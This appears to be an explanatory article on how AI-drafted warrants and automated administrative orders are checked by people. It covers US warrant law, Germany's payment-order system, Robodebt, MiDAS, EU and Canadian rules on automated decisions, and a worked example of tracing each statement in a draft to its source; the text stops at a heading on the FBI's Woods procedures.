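# Human verification of AI-produced warrants and administrative orders before they are carried out

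## What the orders are and where AI enters

An order is a binding decision by a court or public authority that permits or requires action against a person. Examples are search warrants, tax demands and licence cancellations. Police, courts and agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise evidence, draft orders and, in some administrative systems, decide the outcome. Human verification means that a person examines an AI-produced order before anyone carries it out. The timing matters because a search, an arrest or an emptied bank account is hard to undo, and the affected person may learn of the order only when officers arrive.

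Most of the law on checking orders is older than AI. It assumes that a particular person carried out each step, such as an officer swearing to facts, a judge reading them, or an official weighing a file.

### The life of a search warrant

A warrant is an order that authorises officers to search, seize or arrest. The United States has unusually explicit rules on warrants, and the Congressional Research Service's *Fourth Amendment Search Warrant Requirements* (2026) includes a case, *United States v. Conley*, that shows most stages of the process. Investigators traced illegal gambling machines to a company registered at a certain address and learned that its owner had an earlier conviction involving illegal gambling devices. A municipal officer put this into an affidavit, a written statement under oath, and applied for a warrant to search the building.

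The person who swears to such a statement is the affiant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution allows no warrant without an oath or affirmation, so somebody has to vouch for the facts personally. The application then goes to the issuing authority, which is the judge, magistrate or official in whose name the order is issued. In the United States that person must be "neutral and detached". The decision is ex parte, meaning that the judge hears only one side. The target is absent and usually unaware of the application, because a warning would give them time to move the evidence, so nobody taking part has an interest in finding flaws in the affidavit.

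The judge must find probable cause, the US standard for warrants and arrests. This means facts that show a fair probability of a crime or of finding evidence. The Supreme Court has refused to define it as a percentage. It requires more than reasonable suspicion, but the judge need not think the allegation is more likely true than false. The facts must also connect the suspected crime to the place to be searched.

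Judges may infer a link between a crime and the place to be searched, but they may not guess at one, and the line between inference and guesswork is thin. In *United States v. Garza*, police had documented a man's part in delivering cocaine but had no evidence about his home. The court upheld the search of the home because drug dealers are likely to keep evidence where they live. In *United States v. Wilson*, police searched the apartment of a man's girlfriend after he brandished a gun at a restaurant. The Fifth Circuit held the warrant invalid because nothing in the affidavit linked the apartment to the incident. An affiant can sometimes fill such a gap from professional experience. In *United States v. Corleto*, an agent's opinion that people who hold child pornography commonly store it on portable devices in several places was enough to justify searching a vehicle. A language model can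 write a similar statement for any affiant, regardless of what the affiant has seen.

If the application satisfies the judge, the judge signs an order that describes the place to search and the things to seize. Under the federal rules, all this can happen by telephone or other reliable electronic means, so the signed warrant may reach the officers as a file. The executing officer, who carries out the order, then has at most 14 days to do so. Officers must search in the daytime unless the judge has allowed otherwise. They must also leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt, and return the warrant to the court with an inventory.

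The officer who executes a warrant need not be the person who swore the affidavit, and may have read only the warrant. That is why lawyers call an order facially valid when the document alone shows no defect. The warrant in *United States v. Cardwell* failed on its own wording because its only limit on the seizure of business papers was that they be evidence or instruments of tax evasion, which left the searching officers to decide what that covered. The gap in *Wilson* was in the affidavit, so an officer holding only the warrant could not have found it.

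The first judge's decision to issue the warrant matters most in this sequence, yet it involves the fewest people. A defendant can ask the court to exclude the evidence only after the search, and reviewing courts give the first judge's finding "great deference", looking only for a substantial basis behind it. In *Conley*, the officer had written that he wanted "better insight" into the gambling operation, which sounds more like curiosity than evidence, but the Third Circuit upheld the warrant on the strength of the other allegations. Even a defective warrant may not lead to exclusion, because US courts admit evidence that an officer gathered in objective good faith within the warrant's terms.

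### A tax demand

An administrative order comes from a public authority acting under statute, and it can be issued without a sworn statement or a judge's review. In a US federal income tax case, for example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) compares a return with what employers and banks have reported, finds a mismatch and proposes more tax. If the taxpayer does not agree, the agency sends a notice of deficiency, a formal letter stating the amount it means to charge.

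The taxpayer normally has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, and a petition stops the agency from collecting while the court decides. If the taxpayer does nothing, the agency records the debt and demands payment. If the taxpayer still does not pay, the agency sends another notice, which gives at least 30 days' warning and the chance of a hearing. It can then take wages or bank balances without going to court. Rules differ in other countries, and in Germany an objection does not by itself suspend the duty to pay.

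Unlike a search, which cannot begin until a judge acts, the tax bill becomes enforceable unless the recipient acts. This has an advantage, since the taxpayer gets notice and knows their own income better than any official. But the safeguard works only if the letter arrives and the recipient understands it and answers in time. If the recipient doesn't answer, there may be no human judgment anywhere in the process. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court held that a penalty did not need the written supervisory approval the law usually requires, because a computer program had determined it without a human examiner.

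### Three ways AI produces an order

"AI-produced order" can mean that an AI system supplied the facts, the text or the outcome, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

AI can write the supporting facts. *Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (Smith, Shute and colleagues, 2025) lists summaries of incident and arrest reports among its uses. Its example is a request to summarise a body-camera transcript for a court brief, and the sample output describes a suspect "who is visibly agitated" and who then resists. A transcript records speech, so the footage or an officer who was there would have to confirm that the suspect looked agitated. If an officer copies the phrase into an affidavit and swears to it, it would read as something the officer saw and have the standing of the officer's own testimony.

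AI can also draft the order that a person signs. Brazil's courts use AI this way on a large scale. The National Council of Justice (CNJ) oversees them, and its *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025) lists 157 AI projects across 43 courts. Of these, 92 were already in regular use, and 82 use generative AI, mainly for drafts, procedural orders and judgments.

The value of a judge's signature on such a draft depends a good deal on whether the judge decided the case before the AI wrote the draft. In Folhapress' *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle* (2026), the São Paulo judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem describes reading the file, deciding the case, and only then telling the software to write a draft modeled on his earlier rulings, which he then revises. He will not discuss the merits with an AI system before deciding, because he thinks it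 biases the judge. His colleague Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho starts complex cases with his own analysis. In repetitive ones, he sometimes enters only a general prompt containing his usual positions, and he and his staff then compare the result with the file, so he has a proposed outcome before he has formed a view. Both judges check and sign their drafts, and a reader could not tell from the judgments which method was used.

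A third judge, Fabiana Alves Rodrigues, encourages her staff to avoid AI and wants to know when they use it. When assistants write without AI, she knows each one's weak points and where to look harder, but AI text can look fine and be made up. All three judges were talking about court work in general rather than warrants, but any judge with an AI-drafted warrant faces the same choice of sequence. Two US judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders containing errors, according to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS, a business news site.

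Finally, software can issue the order without a human deciding the individual case, as it does with some European courts' payment orders for uncontested debts and as it did with the penalty in *Walquist*. Such software may do no more than apply fixed rules to data, without learning or generating text. That makes its errors easier to reproduce and trace, but still no official has considered the recipient's case.

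These routes can also combine. If one tool summarises the police report and another turns the summary into a draft warrant, the judge reads a fluent document two steps away from anything a witness said.

### How many judges use AI

The best US figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Only two judges out of 110 (1.8%) used AI to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions, and two used it to make decisions.

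Magistrate judges matter most here because they handle most federal warrant applications. Four of the 32 who replied (12.5%) reported using AI daily, compared with 2.3% of district judges, but that is a small sample. Judges who were strongly interested in AI, or reluctant to admit using it, may also have been more or less likely to reply. Jaitley and colleagues add that judges probably under-report what their staff do. One in five judges prohibited AI in chambers, and about one in four had no official policy.

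Brazilian judges' use of AI has risen sharply, according to *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026), which reports CNJ data. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, so a person who receives a Brazilian court order can seldom count on being told whether AI was involved.

Some of the rise may reflect a move from private experiment to daily work. Justen (2026) notes that in the CNJ's 2024 study, about half of judges and staff had already tried generative AI, but most described professional use as rare. Justen also thinks it reasonable to suppose that the courts turned to AI at least partly to cope with an enormous caseload. American state courts may differ. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports, from a judge's conference remarks, that a survey of 135 San Diego County judges drew a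 response rate of only 10 to 12%.

The figures for agencies are less detailed. In 2025, 94% of judicial bodies and 55% of executive bodies at the federal and state levels in Brazil used AI, according to Agência Brasil's *IA está presente em 6 de cada 10 órgãos públicos federais* (2026). The survey counted bodies, not orders, so it doesn't show how many tax demands or licence decisions involved AI.

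### Can an AI system issue a warrant alone?

In the US federal courts, an AI system cannot issue a warrant, because the federal rules give that power to a judge. The Constitution is somewhat less specific about who may hold it. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed court clerks who were not lawyers to issue some arrest warrants, provided they were neutral, detached and able to determine probable cause. The case was about which people could issue warrants, so it did not address whether an AI system could.

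Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence* that the New York court system's advisory committee says judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. In Brazil, the regional newspaper Tribuna de Minas reports that the CNJ councillor responsible for the court system's AI rules said no one will be judged by a robot; AI is only to support judges.

None of these works records an AI system issuing a search or arrest warrant by itself. But none surveys criminal procedure worldwide, so the question remains open for countries other than these two.

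### What a check has to settle

Whoever checks an order before it takes effect has four questions to answer.

An order is genuine if the issuing authority made it and the officer's copy matches the text the authority approved. A forged or altered file can look genuine on a screen, so confirmation has to come from the issuing court or agency.

To check whether an order's facts are true, the checker needs the evidence behind the affidavit or the tax file. Williams distinguishes false statements from errors of omission, such as leaving out a material fact, which a reader can find only by redoing the work. In an ex parte application, the one person likely to notice the missing fact is absent.

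Even when the facts are true, the law supports the order only if they meet the legal standard and the cited rules and cases exist and apply. Saxena reports that a California appeal court reprimanded a trial judge in March 2026 for signing an order without checking the parties' citations.

The reviewer also has to check that the order is still in force. A federal search warrant lapses if officers do not use it in time. A judge may have withdrawn an order, or a taxpayer may have paid or filed a petition the week before. The facts behind an order can also go stale before it expires. Few kinds of evidence would still be in a house after three years, but business records can be an exception. In *United States v. Abboud*, the Sixth Circuit accepted a 2002 search for records of financial crimes from 1999 on the ground that people create business records in order to keep them.

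## Orders issued without a human decision, and the law that limits them

Some authorities issue orders that no official has considered, under laws that allow it. German courts have issued payment orders this way since 1982. Australia and the US state of Michigan used similar methods to recover welfare money, and both later compensated people they had wrongly pursued. All three systems only applied fixed rules, but software determined the outcome in each, and each ran long enough for others to examine the results.

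### Germany's automated payment order

A German creditor with an unpaid bill can sue or ask a court for a payment order. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, the creditor fills in a standard form with the amount and a brief statement of the claim, and sends no contract, invoice or other evidence. The court issues the order without examining whether the debtor owes the money.

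Software carries out nearly every step. According to Šijanski and Barber, in *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)*, the program checks whether the type of claim qualifies, whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the form is complete. The creditor picks the claim from a catalogue of 46 standard types. The program asks the creditor to supply anything missing and refuses claims for interest above the legal limit. It passes unusually large sums and serious inconsistencies to a *Rechtspfleger*, a court officer with legal training who is not a judge. That officer remains formally in charge and can call for a printout of any case. Otherwise nobody looks at the application, and the order carries a printed stamp instead of a signature.

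The debtor has two weeks from delivery to oppose the order, which comes with an opposition form and a notice that the court has not examined the claim. The debtor need not give reasons. Opposition blocks enforcement, and a creditor who still wants the money must substantiate the claim in ordinary litigation.

If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which has the force of a default judgment. Late opposition counts until the court issues this second order. The debtor then has two more weeks to object, and an objection moves the case to an ordinary court. But the enforcement order is provisionally enforceable, so the creditor may start collecting during those two weeks, and only the first chance to object is certain to come before enforcement.

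The justice ministry's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (JM NRW, 2026) shows 1,802,138 payment-order cases in North Rhine-Westphalia alone in 2025, about 6% more than the year before. The Stuttgart court has handled around 30 million cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024). So roughly two applications in three ended in an enforceable order, after 42 days on average.

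Several features make it tolerable for a court to issue debt orders without a human decision. Most debtors know whether they borrowed the money or received the goods, so they can judge the claim better than a court officer could from a form. The court is not the creditor and gains nothing from the debt. The order makes clear that no judge has found the claim proven. The debtor can oppose it with one form, and the creditor must then prove the claim.

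The law also excludes some claims. A creditor cannot use the procedure for consumer credit with interest more than 12 percentage points above the base rate, or for a payment that depends on something the creditor has yet to do. Nor can a creditor use it if the debtor's address is unknown and the court would have to serve the order by public notice. This last exclusion is important because a court can infer nothing from a debtor's silence if the debtor never received the order.

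Even so, the procedure treats silence as agreement, and people stay silent for other reasons. Infodienst Schuldnerberatung (2026), an information service for German debt advisers, warns that a final order is valid whether or not the original claim was justified, and that debtors can challenge it only in extreme cases. It tells advisers to look first for orders that a client can still oppose. Šijanski and Barber, by contrast, think the procedure strongly protects both sides' rights, and they attribute a missed first deadline to the debtor's negligence. That seems too harsh on someone who is ill or already overwhelmed by debt. Nobody knows how many of Stuttgart's 20 million enforcement orders rested on unjustified claims, because no court examined the claims.

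### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also left recipients to correct mistakes, but here the government was the creditor, and it calculated and collected the debts. The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Justice Beach (2026) writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't give enough information was deemed to owe a debt. The government then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

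Averaging gave wrong results for anyone with uneven earnings. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The tax office has a total of A$13,000, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The student therefore appears to have earned an undeclared A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, even though each report was correct. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation whose author wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, notes that averaging was especially unsuited to students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

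Human compliance officers would ordinarily investigate such a mismatch and contact the people involved, but the online phase of the scheme removed that step. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered roughly A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. An error rate is hard to give. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging, so all of those debts were legally wrong. Some people may still have been overpaid benefits, but averaging could not show who or by how much.

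In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) declared a debt decision invalid where it depended on fortnightly income, relied only on averaged tax data, and was made without other evidence that the person earned at a steady rate. These conditions apply whether or not a human took part, so an official who did the same averaging by hand would have produced an equally invalid debt. Australian social security law lets the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as the department head's own.

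IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who sums up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", the remedy people usually draw from the case. But a human would have helped only by getting payslips or other evidence of when the recipient earned the money. People did review some of the debts afterwards. Beach notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions and that the government had legal advice against it. The scheme continued because a win for one recipient did not change the rule for others.

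The government stopped raising debts on averaging alone in November 2019 and decided in 2020 to reduce all averaged debts to zero, according to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. When Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the system was unlawful. The public inquiry then brought out new material, and in June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. It covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, a knowing or reckless abuse of power. It also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone the scheme had pursued.

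### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went further than Robodebt, because it accused people of fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency began using it in October 2013. When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, the system sent the claimant a standard questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take wages and tax refunds.

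Fraud requires intent, and mismatched records don't show it. An employer may have reported the wrong dates, or the claimant may have misread a form. Before automation, an examiner had to consider which explanation fitted. MiDAS skipped that step and treated a claimant's failure to reply as evidence of fraud.

Unusually, the Michigan agency later reviewed its cases and published error rates. A partial review showed that about 93% of 22,427 automated fraud findings were wrong. Fuller results, released in August 2017, showed that the findings were wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases the computer had decided alone and in 44% of the 22,589 cases with some human involvement, about 44,000 wrong findings in total.

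The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure the benefit of human review, because cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups and staff may have seen more of the cases in which a claimant had replied. But the 44% error rate shows that "some human involvement" can still leave many errors uncorrected.

The automated findings stopped in 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the agency for damages over violations of their right to due process under the state constitution. The state agreed to a US$20 million settlement later that year.

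In both Robodebt and MiDAS, the agency lacked a fact it needed, such as when someone earned money or whether they meant to deceive, and treated the recipient's silence as a substitute. The German procedure mostly avoids this fault. Debtors there also lose if they stay silent, but they can stop the order by submitting a single form without giving reasons. Robodebt's recipients had to supply information that satisfied the agency demanding the money.

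### An official who approves everything unread

Most laws on automated decisions depend on whether a human decided. Suppose a licensing official receives AI recommendations to cancel licences. She can refuse any of them, but she approves every one without opening the file, and each order goes out in her name. This is nominal review, which means approval by someone who can refuse an order but does not examine the evidence and legal rules that must support it. Whether her approval counts as a human decision depends on which law applies.

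### Who may issue a US warrant

For warrants, the equivalent is a magistrate who signs every AI-drafted warrant without reading it. Legal analysis usually starts with *Shadwick*, which let court clerks issue some arrest warrants. The clerk who signed the impaired-driving warrant in that case worked under a judge's supervision and had no ties to the police or prosecutors. The Supreme Court thought a clerk could judge probable cause for minor offences such as trespass or drunkenness. It left open whether a state could give this power to someone entirely outside the judicial branch.

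Even if courts applied the same tests to an AI system, it would be hard to show that a system a police department had bought and configured was neutral.

The tests in *Shadwick* concern the signer's position and abilities, so a qualified magistrate who reads nothing would pass them. But in *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Court held that officers cannot rely on good faith to keep their evidence admissible if the issuing magistrate "wholly abandoned his judicial role". The Eighth Circuit applied that rule in *United States v. Decker* (1992) to a judge who had signed a search warrant without reading it. So under US law the unread signature does not count as a judicial decision. In *Decker*, however, the warrant failed to list what the officers could seize, which made it fairly plain that the judge had not read it. An AI-drafted warrant is more likely to be complete in form, so it would offer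 less evidence that the magistrate had not read it.

### Whether an unread letter is a decision at all

The Australian tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that requiring human thought behind a decision can hurt the person the requirement seems to protect. A taxpayer with a large debt received a letter offering to settle it, including interest, for a lump sum. He borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office then told him that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it. An officer had entered details into a template system, which generated the letter, and had not read it before it went out.

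The taxpayer had received a clear official letter and acted on it, but the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was the outward act, but no one had reached the conclusion behind it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that automated systems were already changing how agencies decide and that the law should change with them.

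The majority's test suggests that the licensing official made no decision, since she never reached a conclusion about any licence. That could help a licence holder who wants the cancellation struck down, but the same argument would let an agency disown a renewal or a tax waiver that the official had approved in the same way. It could also complicate an appeal, because many appeal rights require a decision to appeal against. The rule that treats a program's output as the department head's decision avoids this problem for social security, but it makes the human part a legal fiction.

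Kerr's approach seems better for recipients. A person who gets an official order should be able to rely on it or challenge it without first proving what went on in an official's mind. Whether anyone examined the case can then affect whether the order is lawful.

### European data protection law

In European Union (EU) law, the limit depends instead on how much of the decision was automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public orders.

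A decision can still count as "solely" automated even if an official clicks to approve it. Under 2018 guidance from EU data protection authorities, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in 2023 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts, where it found that the human role was hardly more than symbolic. Uber is a private company, but the same article binds public authorities. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now also treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

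In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay credit, had scored a woman who was refused a loan. She wanted to know how it had arrived at her score, and the company argued that the lender had made the decision. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the Court reasoned, people would lack protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would owe no duty under Article 22 of the GDPR.

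The licensing official relies completely on the AI recommendation, so under Article 22 her orders count as automated decisions and need a law that authorises such decisions with safeguards. *SCHUFA* suggests that an official who reads each file for a minute but follows the recommendation almost every time may also be drawing strongly on it. The Court did not set a percentage or a minimum reading time, so national courts will have to decide where strong reliance begins.

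The Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR, governs police work against crime. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions with an adverse legal effect unless EU or national law authorises them, and the authorising law must at least give the person a right to human intervention. Consent and contract are not exceptions, which makes sense because a suspect can hardly consent freely to a police decision. If courts read "solely" as they do under the GDPR, a police official who approves every AI recommendation without reading it would breach Article 11 unless a law authorised the automated decisions.

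A right to human intervention does little for a person who first learns about a search when it begins. For covert or surprise measures, a human has to intervene before the order takes effect, without waiting for a request. The Court of Justice came closer to requiring this in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about computer screening of airline passengers. It held that staff must review each automated match individually and that states must give them clear and objective criteria for the review. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change the screening criteria without human review, partly because staff and passengers might then be unable to tell why the system had flagged someone.

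### Germany's rule on discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative order only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no margin of judgment. An order to pay a fee set by a fixed table could qualify, but not an order revoking a licence under a rule that the authority "may" do so if the holder is unreliable, because someone has to weigh what the holder did and whether a milder step would be enough.

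Under German tax law, tax offices may assess a return entirely by computer unless there is reason for an official to handle it. A taxpayer can create that reason by writing in a field on the return meant for circumstances that need a person's attention. This lets the taxpayer ask for human handling before the tax office issues an order, which is earlier than either the German payment procedure or Robodebt allowed.

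Section 35a does not specify how much a person must do before an order stops being fully automated. Read literally, it might require only an official's click. But if the order is discretionary and the official approves it without reading the file, a German court can annul it because the authority failed to use its discretion. Reading the file matters less when the law leaves no discretion, because a court can check the order against the facts and the rule without asking who looked at the file.

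### The EU AI Act's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or to miss what the machine missed. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some biometric matches, the Act requires two people to confirm the result.

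These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as policing, justice and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

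The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that helps courts research facts and apply the law, AI that police use to assess the reliability of evidence, and AI that agencies use to grant or reclaim benefits. It leaves out much of what a tax office does, because the Act's preamble excludes ordinary tax and customs proceedings from the law enforcement category. Under the preamble, software that only carries out rules people wrote also does not count as AI. Robodebt's income averaging would therefore probably have fallen outside the Act, even though it harmed many people.

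The unread approvals expose a weakness in the oversight duty. An agency could buy a system with a clear override button, train the official and give her full authority to refuse, and she could still approve every order without reading it. If the agency knew, it might well be in breach, because the oversight would not be effective. But the Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what she must open, and it does not make the resulting order void. A licence holder would still need administrative or data protection law to get the cancellation overturned.

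### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions that could do more harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires departments to assess each system and assign it one of four levels. Level I effects are reversible and brief, level II effects are likely to be reversible and short-term, level III effects can be difficult to reverse, and level IV effects are irreversible. Systems at levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points and a human must make the final decision.

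The licence cancellations could fall at level II or III, depending on how long the holder would be out of business. At level III, the official's approval satisfies the wording if a "final decision" means the last formal act, but it defeats the purpose of the extra human step, which is required because the harm would be hard to undo. Canadian courts could also set her orders aside under general administrative law, which does not allow an official with discretion to treat someone else's recommendation as binding. The directive is government policy, not a statute, and it does not cover police forces outside the federal government or judges who issue warrants.

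Under most of these laws, the official has not made a real decision, although she has some basis for arguing otherwise under the oversight duty and the directive. Proving this is harder, because her name is on each order and the system records an approval, just as it would if she had reviewed the files carefully. The recipient would need other evidence, such as a log showing that she never opened the files, or review times too short for reading them.

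### When full automation is defensible

There is a good case for issuing some orders without human involvement. Baden-Württemberg's statistics office estimates that typing one paper application into the payment system takes about seven minutes. At that rate, entering North Rhine-Westphalia's 1.8 million cases in 2025 would take about 210,000 hours, or the work of about 130 full-time staff, without any check on whether the debts existed. Staff could not check this anyway, because creditors send no evidence, so requiring a signature on each order would add only nominal review.

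A human signature could even make things worse, because it would suggest that somebody had already checked the claim. A German debtor is told that no court has examined the claim, and so has a reason to check it. Automation also benefits both sides. Šijanski and Barber report that it cut handling time from several weeks to a few days, and low fees let small creditors pursue debts that wouldn't be worth a lawsuit. Software that applies a fixed rule treats like cases alike, while tired or hurried officials may not.

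One argument against issuing orders without a human decision is that decisions that look simple can depend on questions that need evidence. Robodebt's arithmetic assumed that people earn at a steady rate, and MiDAS's comparison of two records included a judgment about honesty. In both systems, the designers had replaced a question that needed evidence with one that software could answer, and nobody handling an individual case could have noticed. The fault therefore recurred in every similar case, affecting more people (433,000 under Robodebt) than one careless official probably could.

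"Reversible" can mislead in the same way. The Australian government could cancel debts and return money, but it could not undo years of distress, and Beach refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to the scheme. Even a small wrongful deduction can cause someone on benefits to miss rent. Reversal also depends on the affected person coming forward, and agencies often pursue the people least able to do that. Murphy noted that many of the welfare recipients were in a poor position to understand or challenge the debts.

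Some of this can be fixed without putting an official back into every case. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff contact a recipient before removing a marker of vulnerability from their file, and that such markers never expire automatically. This directs human attention to the cases where a recipient's silence is most likely to be misread. According to IDM, the inquiry also wanted people affected by automated decisions to have a clear path to review, within a consistent legal framework. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but promised only to consider such a framework.

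On this evidence, full automation is defensible for an order when the agency already has every fact the rule requires, or when the recipient knows the facts and can stop the order with a simple objection. The order should state plainly that no person has examined it, and the agency should not collect money until the recipient has had a real chance to respond. It should never treat a recipient's silence as grounds for an accusation of fraud. Staff should also check a random sample of orders against the evidence, including orders nobody objected to, because a faulty rule may otherwise go unnoticed until thousands of people have paid.

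A search or arrest warrant cannot meet these conditions. The facts are in dispute or unknown, the person it targets must not hear about it in advance, and no objection can stop it. Someone else therefore has to check it against the evidence before it is carried out.

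## Checking the facts an order rests on

The most thorough way to check an order's facts is source tracing, or following each statement to the recording, record or witness it came from. The checker splits the application into single statements, attaches a source to each and compares the two. She then marks which statements are inferences and searches the file for facts that weigh against the order.

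In *What 1,500 search warrants taught me about writing an affidavit*, Auriemma advises officers to name the source of every fact, separate inference from proof and disclose anything that weakens their theory. He also recommends a "backward read" before signing, in which the officer looks for weak points in each paragraph as a defence lawyer would. This read improves the wording, but an invented detail can be clear, specific and relevant, so only someone who looks for its source will notice that it has none.

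### A worked example

In a fictional case, someone breaks into a pharmacy at 11:40 pm on 3 March and steals oxycodone. Detective Reyes wants to search Daniel Hart's apartment. She gives an AI drafting tool the case file, which includes an AI summary of a colleague's body-camera audio, and gets back a fluent warrant application.

Reyes first splits the draft into single statements, because one sentence can contain several. For example, the draft says, "Facial recognition identified the man as Daniel Hart of 12 Mill Street, apartment 4B, and Detective Reyes confirmed the match." If that sentence ended with a citation to Hart's driving licence, the licence would appear to support all of it, although it can support only the address. The whole draft contains eight statements.

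| Statement in the draft | What Reyes finds when she looks for the source |
|---|---|
| Someone broke into the pharmacy at 11:40 pm and took 40 boxes of oxycodone. | The alarm log and the stock count agree with this. |
| A camera recorded a man in a green jacket leaving by the back door at 11:46 pm. | The footage shows it. |
| Facial recognition identified the man as Daniel Hart. | The search returned six candidates, marked as leads. Hart was second. |
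| Reyes confirmed the match by comparing photographs. | She did compare them, after the search had given her Hart's name. |
| A clerk from the shop next door saw Hart behind the pharmacy at about 11:30 pm. | On the audio, the clerk says Hart is "usually out back around then". |
| Hart lives at 12 Mill Street, apartment 4B. | He gave this address for his licence two years ago. |
| Hart carried a large bag into the building shortly after midnight. | There is no source. |
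| In Reyes's experience, burglars often keep stolen drugs at home. | Reyes has worked on two burglaries, and neither involved drugs. |

Attaching a source to each statement shows that the one about the bag has none. A language model could easily add such a detail to an account of a burglary, and this one matters a lot because nothing else places the stolen goods at the apartment.

The clerk's sighting shows why the draft must be checked against the original recording. In both the draft and the AI summary, the clerk saw Hart that night, so comparing them would reveal no problem. On the audio, the clerk only describes a habit. Checking the draft against its sources also shows that "identified" is too strong for second place on a list of six, and that "lives" is too strong for a two-year-old record, although a call to the landlord could settle the address.

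Reyes then marks the inferences. One is that the man in the footage is Hart, which nobody has observed. She infers it from the search results and her own look at the photographs, and the judge needs to see that reasoning to test it. The claim about where burglars keep drugs is also an inference, from experience Reyes doesn't have. Officers' claims of expertise were being copied before AI. Auriemma used to share his complete affidavits as templates, including the paragraphs on his training and experience. A court later summoned him to testify about warrants in a homicide case he had never worked on.

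Omitted facts are harder to find, because Reyes could check all eight statements and never come across them. She has to read the rest of the file and ask what she would expect to see there if Hart were innocent. The file contains a time sheet showing that he clocked out at midnight from a warehouse 20 miles away. Five other people came up in the face search, and nobody has ruled them out. Source tracing would not have revealed the time sheet if no one had asked Hart's employer for it.

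Before the check, the face match, the detective's confirmation, the clerk and the bag all seemed to point to Hart. After it, the only evidence against him would be a list with his name on it and Reyes's opinion of a photograph that the software had chosen for its resemblance, while a time sheet puts him elsewhere. A judge would probably refuse the warrant. But seven of the eight statements had some source, so a checker who asked only whether a source existed would have passed nearly all of the draft.

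The same method works for administrative orders. An official who traced the fortnightly earnings in a Robodebt notice back to the tax record would have found only an annual total.

### The FBI's Woods procedures

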